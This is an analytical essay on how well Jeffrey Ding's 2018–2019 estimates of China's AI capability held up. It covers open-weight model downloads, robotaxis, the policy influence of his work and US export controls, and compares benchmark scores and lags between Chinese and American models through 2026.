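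Commissioner Roy Kamphausen said he wanted to be persuaded, and asked whether Ding was engaged in "special pleading" for the United States and what Chinese scholars would say. Ding answered that Chinese analysts tended to play down their own country's strengths, and that he had taken the software figures from them. He then gave two arguments against his own view. The first was that a new type of chip could let latecomers compete, as earlier changes in chip design had done. The second was that he might be paying too much attention to invention and too little to diffusion, because China could spread American inventions through its economy faster than the United States did. He still expected the United States to do better at diffusion in the long run, partly by avoiding accidents that would destroy people's trust in the technology.

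Another commissioner, Jeffrey Fiedler, objected that the US government had been wrong about how quickly China could modernise its military, and he thought it was generally bad at estimating how long China would take to achieve anything. This is a fair warning about Ding's figures, most of which described a single year. Kania thought that China might have a major advantage in talent in ten or twenty years.

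Thea Lee, who co-chaired the hearing, asked how Americans would recognise a turning point before it was too late. Toner doubted there would be a clear one. Ding suggested watching for "level four" autonomous driving, in which a car needs no human driver within a defined area, because it might create an almost completely new industry.

### Open-weight models

The testimony is most outdated on open source, although the comparison with today is inexact because Ding's figures covered software, such as the tools engineers use to build models. In 2026 the most important open products are the models themselves, and the best open-weight models are Chinese.

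Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. In March 2025, American models had 177 million cumulative downloads and Chinese models had 97 million. Chinese models overtook American ones that summer, and by March 2026 they had 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models. Among the open models that developers adapted to make new ones, the Chinese share rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026.

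Downloads are a rough measure of use. Automated tests download the same small model repeatedly, while a company can download a large model once and serve millions of people with it. The size of the Chinese lead also depends on which downloads are counted. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that China had 44.2% and the United States 27.9% of downloads for models released in 2025, about the same ratio as Lambert and Brand's. But in a Stanford analysis, also reported by The Decoder, China had only 17.1% and the United States 15.8% of all downloads between August 2024 and August 2025. Part of the difference is that about half of all downloads on Hugging Face are of models from individuals or groups with no clear home country (Hugging Face, 2026).

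China's lead in downloads depends on Alibaba, whose Qwen models had 942 million of the 1.15 billion Chinese downloads. Without them, China would be well behind the United States. Qwen had a much smaller share of spending in a September 2026 survey of 400 decision-makers at American businesses, reported in 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026). Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, commissioned the survey. Chinese models received 89% of these businesses' spending on open models. Moonshot's Kimi alone received 61%, and Qwen received only 3%.

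Chinese models received 89% of American companies' spending on open models, but open models made up just 4% of those companies' total spending on models, according to 凤凰网科技's *美国企业开源AI支出89%流向中国模型，调用量连续28周超美国* (2026). Chinese models therefore received about 3.6% of the total. Open models have a higher share of use because they are so cheap. The survey report gives their share as 19%, probably of tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write. Open models cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens and closed ones $0.70. At those prices, 19% of the tokens would come to about 4% of the spending, which matches the reported share.

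Price is clearly a large part of the appeal. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase made two Chinese models the default for its engineers and cut its AI spending by almost half. On OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among many companies' models, Chinese models handled 55% of all tokens in the first week of November 2026, and had been ahead of American ones for 28 weeks. OpenRouter's users probably care more about price than most developers, and the figures leave out developers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

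Toner's argument about platforms now also applies to China. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the same Commission, Luong (2026) describes a feedback loop in which wide use of Chinese open models leads to improvements, which attract more users. An American company that builds on Qwen or Kimi gets a free or cheap model, but its work also strengthens the Chinese developer's position.

American companies are still strong in the hardware that models run on. Hugging Face reports that most models on its site are optimised for Nvidia's chips, though Chinese developers increasingly support domestic chips too. Ding was right in 2019 that China was weak in open source, and the Chinese white paper was right that open source was worth competing for. But Ding was wrong to treat the American advantage as structural, because it lasted about six years, at least for the models that developers build on.

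### Autonomous vehicles

Ding called the American lead in autonomous vehicles "sizeable" but gave no figure for it. The lead in robotaxis, which carry paying passengers without a driver, turned out to be almost two years. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. Baidu received permission to charge for fully driverless rides in Wuhan and Chongqing in August 2022.

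The gap then narrowed. Alphabet announced in April 2025 that Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week, and Baidu reported reaching 250,000 fully driverless rides a week about six months later, in October. The two figures aren't exactly comparable because one counts paid rides and the other driverless rides.

Fleets were also close in size by late 2025. Waymo had about 2,500 cars in November, Baidu had passed 1,000 earlier in the year, and Pony.ai, another Chinese operator, had 961. But Waymo was still growing quickly, and in February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 rides a week. The United States therefore kept its lead here for longer than in open models, though Waymo accounted for most of that lead.

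Ding had also told the commissioners that population might matter less for self-driving cars than people assumed, because Waymo did much of its training in simulation. Waymo stayed ahead while serving a handful of American cities, which fits that view. By Ding's test, both countries have reached the turning point, because these cars drive at level four.

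## What Western governments and commentators took from the work

Ding's research reached journalists, think tanks, a Senate committee and the commission that heard him in 2019. People cited him and invited him to speak, but there is no public evidence that his work changed an official estimate of China's AI capability. There is also little evidence that officials relied on his estimate of "half" or changed policy because of it.

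### Citations and invitations

By GovAI's own account of its success, dozens of news outlets had cited *Deciphering China's AI Dream* by the end of 2018, including *The Washington Post*, Bloomberg and *MIT Technology Review*. GovAI also reported that the BBC had interviewed Ding and that Georgetown University had invited him to lecture to policymakers in Washington. For comparison, more than 50 outlets covered GovAI's report on malicious uses of AI, published the same year.

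Journalists could use Ding's conclusion without his ratio of one half. A month after the 2019 hearing, *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2019) contrasted Ding's view that people exaggerated China's prowess with the conventional wisdom that China was close to leading the world. The conclusion was safer to use because the evidence for an American lead was much stronger than the evidence for the ratio. The ratio was also easy to misread as a measure of how far behind China was, as the Future of Life Institute's interviewer did.

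CSET's *Supporting U.S. Strategic Competitiveness in AI*, a short summary of the hearing, keeps more of the detail. It separates foundational AI, where Ding thought the United States had the advantage, from business applications, where China was doing comparatively well.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) invited Ding to return in 2023, and he testified to the Senate Intelligence Committee that September. Ding (2023) told the senators that a country's ability to spread new technology can predict its long-term growth better than its ability to invent. Congress continued to hear from Ding after he had dropped the index, but his argument had changed.

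His newsletter also grew, from more than 4,000 subscribers in mid-2019 (USCC) to over 6,000 by the end of that year (GovAI) and more than 12,000 by 2023, "including the field's leading policymakers, scholars, and journalists" (USCC 2023). Witnesses usually supply their own biographies, so that description is weak evidence of who read it.

Better evidence of the work's influence comes from a rival, Gregory Allen. In *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), he thanked Ding and nine other people by name for translating Chinese documents on AI, but he reached his own conclusions from the Chinese material. The translations may well have had more effect than Ding's index, because people who disagreed with him could use them too.

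### What official reports used

In November 2020 the Congressional Research Service updated its report *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*. Its pages on China cite Kai-Fu Lee's book *AI Superpowers* for the judgement that China was by far America's closest competitor, and repeatedly cite Elsa Kania on the Chinese military. They don't cite Ding or the AIPI.

The researchers wrote that China was on track to hold 30% of the world's data by 2030, but gave no American share. Ding had left a forecast of the same size out of the index because, without an American figure, a reader can't tell whether 30% would put China ahead.

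The researchers also wrote that China had few boundaries between companies, universities, the army and the central government, and that most analysts saw the country's "unified, whole-of-government effort" as an advantage. Ding had spent much of his report disputing a similar picture of China as a monolith. But the researchers also listed Chinese weaknesses. Over half of American data scientists had more than ten years' experience, while about half of China's had less than five, and China ranked 34th in the world for how often its papers were cited. Congress could have learned from people other than Ding that China was behind in important respects.

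In Europe, FHI's wider work is easier to find than its research on China. GovAI records that Dafoe spoke at a hearing of the European Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence in 2018, and that Miles Brundage wrote a chapter for a study by the Parliament's Scientific Foresight Unit. Brundage's chapter argued for conditional optimism about AI in general.

The testimony did little to constrain anyone, as the USCC's later actions show most clearly. In 2019 Ding had advised the commission to worry less about "supremacy over China". Five years later, in the annual report that contains USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), it urged Congress to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. The commission's membership had changed by then and ChatGPT had appeared, so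 this was not simply a rejection of Ding's advice. In 2026 it published a paper closer to his later thinking, in which Luong argues that Chinese firms could gain lasting advantages from using AI widely in factories and robots, even if American models stay ahead on tests.

Ding had also asked Congress to improve its knowledge of both countries before acting. In June 2026, CNAS (2026) was still recommending that the Commerce Department publish a report on China's AI every six months. Intelligence agencies may have used Ding's work in secret assessments, but outsiders cannot check this.

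### Three rival accounts

Lee's *AI Superpowers* came out in September 2018, six months after Ding's report. Lee had run Google's business in China and then founded Sinovation, an investment firm with stakes in Chinese AI companies. He argued that the great discoveries in deep learning had already happened and that the main work of the coming years would be implementation. Success would then depend less on a few brilliant researchers than on plentiful data, tough entrepreneurs and a helpful government, and Lee thought China was strong in all three.

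He put numbers on the balance between the two countries for four kinds of AI:

| Kind of AI | China–US balance in 2018 | Lee's forecast for about 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Internet, such as recommending videos | 50–50 | 60–40 |
| Business, such as deciding on loans | 10–90 | 30–70 |
| Perception, such as recognising faces | 60–40 | 80–20 |
| Autonomous, such as driving cars | 10–90 | 50–50 |

Lee did not average these figures, but a plain average gives China 32.5 and the United States 67.5 in 2018. That is a ratio of 0.48, close to the 0.53 in Ding's index. The match may be luck, because the two men used unrelated methods and Lee's figures were one investor's judgement. The difference lay in Lee's forecasts, which average 55 to 45 in China's favour. He expected China to go from about half of America's strength to a small lead in five years, while Ding's index contained no forecast. A reader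 who accepted both accounts of 2018 could still be alarmed by Lee's forecasts.

Allen relied on conversations with foreign ministry officials, leaders of military AI research organisations and company executives, whom he met on five trips to China in 2018 and 2019. He described the trips in later testimony published by CSIS, another Washington think tank. He concluded that China's leaders thought AI critical to military and economic power but saw serious Chinese weaknesses in top talent, technical standards, software platforms and semiconductors. Many of these weaknesses also appear in Ding's testimony of the same year, though Allen described Chinese ambition in more urgent terms.

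Allen also found concern in China about an arms race. CNAS (2019) quotes a 2018 white paper in which CAICT, the industry ministry's institute, asked the government to "avoid Artificial Intelligence arms races among countries". CAICT was writing for its own government, so it had less reason to sound peaceful than Chinese officials speaking to an American visitor.

The National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI), which Congress set up in 2018, had much more official weight than Lee, Allen or Ding. Schmidt chaired it and Work was his deputy; both had raised the alarm in 2017. In NSCAI's *Interim Report* of November 2019, they wrote that they feared America could lose its place as the leading innovator and that rivals might use AI against American infrastructure. According to Fortune (2019), they mainly asked for more money for AI research and a workforce trained in AI. In the final report of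 March 2021, the commissioners judged that China could overtake the United States within a decade if trends did not change.

That judgement is compatible with Ding's statement that China was "not poised to overtake the U.S.", since the commissioners and Ding both accepted that the United States was ahead. The commissioners were considering what would happen if the United States did nothing, while Ding was asking whether it had time to think before acting.

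The influence of one of Work's ideas can be traced in public documents. The Congressional Research Service's 2020 report described his proposal for an "AI Training Corps", in which the Pentagon would pay for people's technical education in return for two days' training a month and two weeks a year. In 2021 the NSCAI recommended a reserve corps of civilian technologists. Work was by then one of its commissioners, which helped. No similar public record links Ding's advice to a later recommendation.

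### "Beyond the AI Arms Race"

Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding reviewed Lee's book for *Foreign Affairs* in November 2018 under the title "Beyond the AI Arms Race". They objected to treating AI as a contest in which any Chinese gain was an American loss. They argued that AI had many uses, most of them peaceful, and that both countries could benefit from the same advance in medicine or translation. The two countries' researchers and companies also depended on one another. A government that thought only about winning might weaken its own industry by cutting these ties, or rush unsafe systems into use. The other government would then respond, starting a real race.

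Zwetsloot and Dafoe took the point about safety further in a 2019 article for *Lawfare*, a website on law and national security. People usually divided the risks of AI into accidents and misuse. According to GovAI's summary, they added a third source of risk, the political and economic structures that can push even competent, well-meaning leaders into dangerous choices. On this view, a race can cause a disaster even if neither government wants one and no engineer makes an unusual mistake.

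The best answer to these arguments is in the NSCAI's reports. Military advantage is zero-sum, and shared gains in medicine do not make up for losing a war. The commissioners also warned that people alone could not defend against attackers using AI at machine speed, so a country that held back while its rival went ahead would leave itself exposed.

The argument therefore depends on whether accidents and loss of control are a greater threat than a hostile army with better AI. If they are, the main worry should be speed, whoever is ahead; otherwise, it should be coming second. Better figures on Chinese capability can help in judging how urgent the military threat is, but they can't settle which threat is greater.

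In practice the two camps overlapped. Klein reported in the *South China Morning Post* that the NSCAI held that the United States could compete "without ending collaborative AI research and severing all technology commerce", a position Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding could have agreed with.

### How belief in a race prevailed

By the mid-2020s, most of Washington assumed that the United States was in a close race with China. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by declaring that the country is in a race for global dominance in AI. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, from the America First Policy Institute, a group allied with the administration, says the United States has only a "slight lead" and that theft kept China from falling irrecoverably behind.

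Transformer traces the part that companies played. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The next year Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that American companies would fall behind Chinese ones if technologies such as facial recognition were restricted. In 2024 a California bill would have required safety tests for powerful models, and its opponents campaigned on the claim that it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's 2025 submission on the AI Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times.

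Defence suppliers made similar arguments. Alexandr Wang, head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. By Stanford's figures, the United States was far ahead in private investment in 2023. Wang may have meant government spending, which would make this another case of Ding's "AI abstraction problem". The Pentagon's requests for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The companies' lobbying could have contributed to the increase, but the timing doesn't show how much.

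An argument can be true even if a company has an interest in it, and there was evidence of a real threat. The Congressional Research Service described Chinese research on AI for cyber operations and a swarm of 1,000 drones that a university with military ties flew at a Chinese air show in 2017. It also quoted the Justice Department's finding that over 90% of its cases of economic espionage for a state from 2011 to 2018 involved China. That figure depends on which cases prosecutors chose to pursue, but only a very large bias in their choices could explain it away. China didn't need to match the United States to pose a threat, since a country with half its rival's capability can still build dangerous weapons or use facial recognition to repress a minority. Ding's own newsletter had reported such use of facial recognition in Xinjiang.

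The claim that both countries are racing towards AGI has less support. In *China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge*, Chan (2026) told a House committee that Chinese policymakers wanted to use AI as a general-purpose technology across the economy and were not aiming for AGI. Transformer found no mention of AGI in the government's "AI Plus" plan and no sign that officials were pooling the country's compute for one large effort. Some Chinese companies are pursuing AGI, and a government can change its policy quickly. Still, this evidence fits Ding's account of many actors with different aims better than the idea of a single state racing towards AGI.

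Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, goes further and doubts that the race has a finish line. He grants that the security concerns are real and that officials may know things the public doesn't. But he argues that the first country to reach AGI would dominate permanently only if rivals couldn't copy it, and America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years. He compares the situation to the Stag Hunt, a game theory problem in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. In his version, the United States is chasing the stag by itself while China collects hares, which stand for everyday uses of AI.

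In the stag hunt, a lone hunter always fails, so the comparison assumes that one country can't build AGI alone. That assumption is disputed, and nobody knows whether it is true. If one country can build AGI alone, trying to do so may be a sensible gamble as well as a dangerous one.

Belief in the race also did less to determine policy than its promoters suggested. Biden's officials used it to justify keeping advanced chips from China. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, used it to argue for selling American chips widely, so that the world would run on American technology. Even if Ding had persuaded everyone that China had half of America's capability, they would still have had to choose between those policies.

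### Where the export controls came from

Williams (2025), in *Winning the Defining Contest*, dates a new era in the two countries' competition to the last months of 2022. On 7 October that year, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and of the equipment for making them. (Transformer adds model weights to the list, but the department did not try to control those until January 2025.)

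Some of the people behind the rules had links to FHI. Citing reporting by *WIRED*, Transformer traces the main work to Jason Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, whose time at CSET and the White House science office overlapped. Matheny had studied existential risk at FHI, then became CSET's founding director and served on the NSCAI before joining the White House in 2021. Chhabra and Buchanan both became White House technology advisers. Matheny left to run the research organisation RAND in July 2022, three months before the rules came out, so he could have helped prepare them but was not in government for the final decision.

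A public paper supports part of this account. In April 2020 Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn of CSET argued that the United States and its allies should restrict exports of chip-making equipment to keep China dependent on democracies for advanced chips. The 2022 export controls followed the same reasoning. Flynn had worked at FHI, and Ding thanked him in the 2018 report for his comments.

Other people from the institute had argued against relying on export controls. In *Export Controls in the Age of AI* (2019), Jade Leung, Dafoe and Sophie-Charlotte Fischer wrote that history gave little reason to expect careless controls to work on a technology with both civilian and military uses. GovAI summarized the paper as saying that controls were at best one tool among many, "and a niche one at that". FHI had no single effect on this policy because it trained or employed people who took opposite sides.

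The government's stated reasons also had little to do with Ding's question. The Commerce Department cited military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses, none of which depended on how close China was overall. In September 2022 the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that America must keep "as large of a lead as possible". He was speaking at a conference held by the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt had founded to continue the NSCAI's work.

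One of FHI's own arguments could support Sullivan. Dafoe tentatively held that a race is safer when the leader is far ahead. Someone who accepted this view, and trusted the United States to use its lead to work on safety, could favour the controls for the same reasons that had led FHI to study China. But the argument fails if the leader treats a larger lead as a reason to go faster.

### Safety researchers and their funders

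The work was most obviously useful to people who already worried about advanced AI. Ding thanks Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI at the Open Philanthropy Project, for comments on the 2018 report, so at least one person at a major funder knew the research before it was published. Open Philanthropy awarded FHI £13.3 million that year, but the grant was for the whole institute, and no public evidence connects it to the estimate of China's capability.

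Open Philanthropy also paid for most of CSET's launch in 2019, with a grant of $55 million. Toner and Zwetsloot both moved there. GovAI's report for 2019 lists papers that Zwetsloot wrote with CSET colleagues on keeping foreign AI researchers in the United States, which continued the practical side of the *Foreign Affairs* article. (Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's main funder as well, as Transformer discloses.)

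Others used the research to look for partners in China. At a 2019 conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time, Brian Tse spoke about reducing AI risk by improving coordination with China. Dafoe spoke on AI governance at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that year. For finding partners, Ding's evidence that some Chinese thinkers took the dangers of AI seriously was more useful than his index.

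## How Chinese and American models compare

In 2018 Ding had to estimate capability from inputs, because AI systems did such different jobs that no single test could rank them. Language models made direct comparison much easier. Companies in both countries now build models that answer questions, write software and solve mathematics problems, so researchers can give them the same tests and measure the gap in performance.

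### Points, months and votes

The simplest measure is the difference between two models' scores on one test. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, combines many tests, using a method that psychologists developed for exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

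p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

CAISI (2026) estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the test results, then scales ability so that every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. This 460-point lead multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

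Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measures the gap in months. It combines many tests into one index, takes the best Chinese score on a given day, and counts back to the last day when the best American model was no better. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal.

Models whose scores differ by only a few points can be many months apart. On 1 December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the best American score on the index, 154.0. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, one of the top Chinese models, had 145.3, which was 8.7 points, or less than 6%, lower. But OpenAI had already passed Qwen3-Max's score on 16 April, when it released o3 with 146.8, so China was seven and a half months behind.

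The length of the lag depends on how fast the leader is improving:

lag in months ≈ gap in points / points gained per month

Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, or about 1.2 a month. At that rate, 8.7 points again amounts to about seven and a half months. On a test where the best score rises by a third of a point a month, a two-point lead amounts to six months.

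The third measure is user votes. On the website Arena, people type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site ranks models by their wins. Votes show what people like, which exams can miss, but voters can't always tell whether a confident answer is correct. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in the site's text ranking, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

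### Two estimates from 2023

Ding returned to the question in *Recent Trends in China’s Large Language Model Landscape* (April 2023), written with Jenny Xiao, a political scientist at Columbia University. They studied 26 large Chinese models from 2020 to 2022, interviewed researchers at leading laboratories, and concluded that the best Chinese models were "not far behind" the best Western ones.

Their evidence was model size and test results. OpenAI's GPT-3, from May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Huawei and its partners released PanGu-α, with 207 billion, in April 2021, and the server maker Inspur released a model with 245 billion that October. The test results included a record that Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 set on SuperGLUE, a collection of English-language tasks.

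A model's size turned out to be a poor proxy for its capability. In 2022 DeepMind showed that the amount of training text may matter as much as the number of parameters, and Ding and Xiao noted that the race to build larger models then slowed. They also found evidence that a shortage of compute had held some Chinese models back. Huawei's team had stopped training PanGu-α after 40 billion tokens, about one for every five parameters, and Alibaba had cut a planned 120-day training run to 35 days. Ding and Xiao also pointed out that WuDao 2.0, which the English-language press had called the largest language model ever, was a series of separate models, and that no paper clearly described the one with 1.75 trillion parameters.

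A bigger problem was that the American models in the comparison were getting old. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a month before the study came out. By Epoch AI's count, no Chinese model passed GPT-4 until May 2024, 14 months after its release. That is the longest lag Epoch AI has recorded.

In *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (*Foreign Affairs*, June 2023), Toner, Xiao and Ding gave a much lower estimate of Chinese strength. They addressed the fear in Congress that regulating AI would let China pull ahead. Chinese researchers had told them that the country's language models were at least two or three years behind. They argued that Chinese laboratories depended heavily on research published abroad, and expected chip controls and censorship to slow the laboratories' progress further. They concluded that the United States could regulate AI without letting China pull ahead.

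If the lag had stayed at two or three years, a Chinese model would have matched GPT-4 between March 2025 and March 2026. One did so about a year before that range began. Epoch AI's figures can't show whether the estimate was right when the article appeared, because they start in January 2023, too late to record a two-year lag by that June. Some people in the field still think it was about right. Zhang Yaqin, who founded Tsinghua University's institute for AI industry research, said in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough. But Toner, Xiao and Ding did not foresee how quickly the lag would shrink.

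### From R1 to Kimi K3

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem before answering, and stock markets fell around the world. R1 scored 139.3 on Epoch AI's index, roughly three points below the model OpenAI had released a month earlier. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, describes R1 as the clearest sign that an American lead once put at three years or more had shrunk to months. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) puts the earlier lead at up to five years, so its size seems to have been uncertain.

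In September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models performed worse and cost more than American ones. Two months later, it judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model yet, though still behind American models. DeepSeek previewed V4 in April 2026, and CAISI rated it level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. That June, the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) released GLM-5.2, which CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated level with GPT-5.2, then six months old.

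Epoch AI's figures also suggest that the lag has shortened. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average from 2023 to late 2025, with a range of four to 14. In a later comparison of open-weight and closed models, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. (Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the two comparisons give similar results.)

However, the average gap in points since January was 8, almost the same as the 8.7 of the previous December. A shorter lag in months does not always mean that Chinese models have come closer in ability, because American scores rise in jumps. Epoch AI starts counting months when an American model first passes the Chinese score, so if that model is far better, the gap in points is large from the first day.

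Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It had 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as V4. The testing company Artificial Analysis, which combines several tests into one score, ranked it third in the world, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) found that K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests for which Moonshot published results, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Chow reported that the American lead had seemingly shrunk to weeks, but also quoted Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who said, "I don’t think anybody truly knows what’s going on."

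A week after the announcement, British and American government testers published much less flattering results in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. K3 never gained full control of the target in tests on 41 real flaws in the software that runs Chrome, whereas the best American models did so on about 20.

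K3 also soon lost its high ranking. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that by mid-September it was ninth on Artificial Analysis's list, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. The report cites Stanford's AI researchers among those who thought China was erasing the American lead in 2026. Samm Sacks, the analyst who had studied China's privacy rules, called the gap "narrow and fragile".

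More Chinese companies were near the top by then. Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max in July, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. China Daily reported that Artificial Analysis scored some Chinese rivals above DeepSeek. In late November, however, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls, immature domestic chips and software, and an American crackdown on copying models.

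### Where the "3 percent" came from

In October 2026 several outlets reported that China was only 3% behind the US in AI, which China Daily called the "performance gap" between the two countries' top models. The figure came from Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, who took it from a single ranking, LiveBench. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 there and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026). The 2.3-point difference is 2.8% of the Anthropic model's score.

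The trend is more informative than the figure itself. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Lea earlier found an average gap of 10% to 15% over the previous year, then 9% in May and 6% in June. If LiveBench's questions stayed about equally hard, the best Chinese model did gain on the best American one.

But the 3% figure is a misleading summary of the two countries' positions. V4.1 Flash ranked sixth, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. The percentage gap is also larger when measured by points lost. DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 points out of 100, 14% more than the 16.6 that Anthropic's lost.

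A difference of 2.3 points is also small enough for details of the testing to matter. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on the Chrome test in CAISI's July report and 24% in the joint assessment with the British institute two weeks later.

Converting the 3% into months would require knowing when an American model first scored 81.1. In the same China Daily article, Zhang estimated two to three months but didn't say how he reached that figure. Lea himself warned that such rankings change.

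### Saturated tests and secret ones

CAISI's results for V4 show how much the choice of test matters.

| Test | Subject | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School mathematics contest | 100% | 90% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 96% | 87% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software (public tasks) | 81% | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench | Rewriting software in another language (secret tasks) | 78% | 41% | 44% |
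| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning (largely secret tasks) | 79% | No result | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% | 32% |

On average, V4 was 3.4 points behind GPT-5.5 on the five mathematics and science tests that CAISI used and 28 points behind on the other four. The mathematics tests are saturated: the best models get nearly everything right, so the scores can no longer separate them. GLM-5.2 beat Anthropic's Mythos Preview on one mathematics contest, by 97.8% to 95.0%, but scored barely half as much on PortBench. Small changes in testing can also shift scores by more than such differences. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 instructions supplied by Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and found that its scores were 5% to 10% lower without them.

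Companies can also train a model on public test questions, or on very similar ones, and they choose which results to publish. V4 was level with two-month-old American models on the tests DeepSeek selected, but eight months behind on CAISI's. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance, and it had reason to think that the questions in two of them were not in the models' training data.

The drop in V4's score between the two software tests is not good evidence that DeepSeek trained for the public one. V4 scored 30 points lower on the secret test, PortBench, than on the public test, while GPT-5.5 scored only 3 points lower. But GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, scored 32 points lower, so PortBench may simply be much harder for any model below the top level.

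CAISI's tests have limits too. CAISI belongs to a government competing with China, and outsiders can't check PortBench because its tasks are secret. It also gives hacking a fifth of the weight in its overall score for V4, which suits a security agency but not a company that wants help with accounts. CAISI did report results that favoured DeepSeek, such as V4 costing less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests.

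The British institute estimates a shorter lag for hacking alone than CAISI does for V4 overall. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the institute placed V4 and GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

### Models that the public can't use

Some of the best American models are missing from public rankings. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026. It scored 57.2% on the Chrome test, compared with 40.7% for the best publicly available model in CAISI's July table.

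One forum writer, in *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, put the gap at under two months, excluding Mythos. The writer's main evidence was that Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 54 on Artificial Analysis's index, compared with 53 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February. Another view in the same discussion was that the best model inside each company matters more than the best one on sale, because companies can use their private models to build the next ones.

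A business choosing a model can reasonably compare only the models it can buy, but a government worried about cyberattacks or a race to advanced AI should consider all the models that exist, including private ones. Chinese companies may also have private models that are better than their public ones. Anthropic itself says that these companies have begun to keep their best models proprietary, so public rankings may understate both countries' capabilities.

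### The dispute over copying

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) accused Chinese laboratories of distilling American models on a large scale and without permission. It said that distillation, talent and loopholes in the export controls together explained how the laboratories had stayed only "several months" behind. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, later accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model.

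Anthropic competes with these companies and wants tighter controls on them, so its account needs independent evidence. The Decoder saw some in K3's poor hacking results. The public versions of American models block much hacking work, so a company that trained on their answers would find few examples to copy. But K3 beat GLM-5.2 on both hacking tests, so it was not unusually weak for a Chinese model, and test scores can't show where a model's training data came from.

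These reports include little Chinese response to the accusations. 凤凰网's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026), an article by the news site 观察者网, calls them groundless but offers no counter-evidence. Ding was openly sceptical of Anthropic's general view and, twelve days after the company's paper appeared, published an issue of ChinAI titled "Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition". His 2018 report had also offered a more innocent explanation for fast catch-up, that Chinese researchers could quickly reproduce the best published algorithms.

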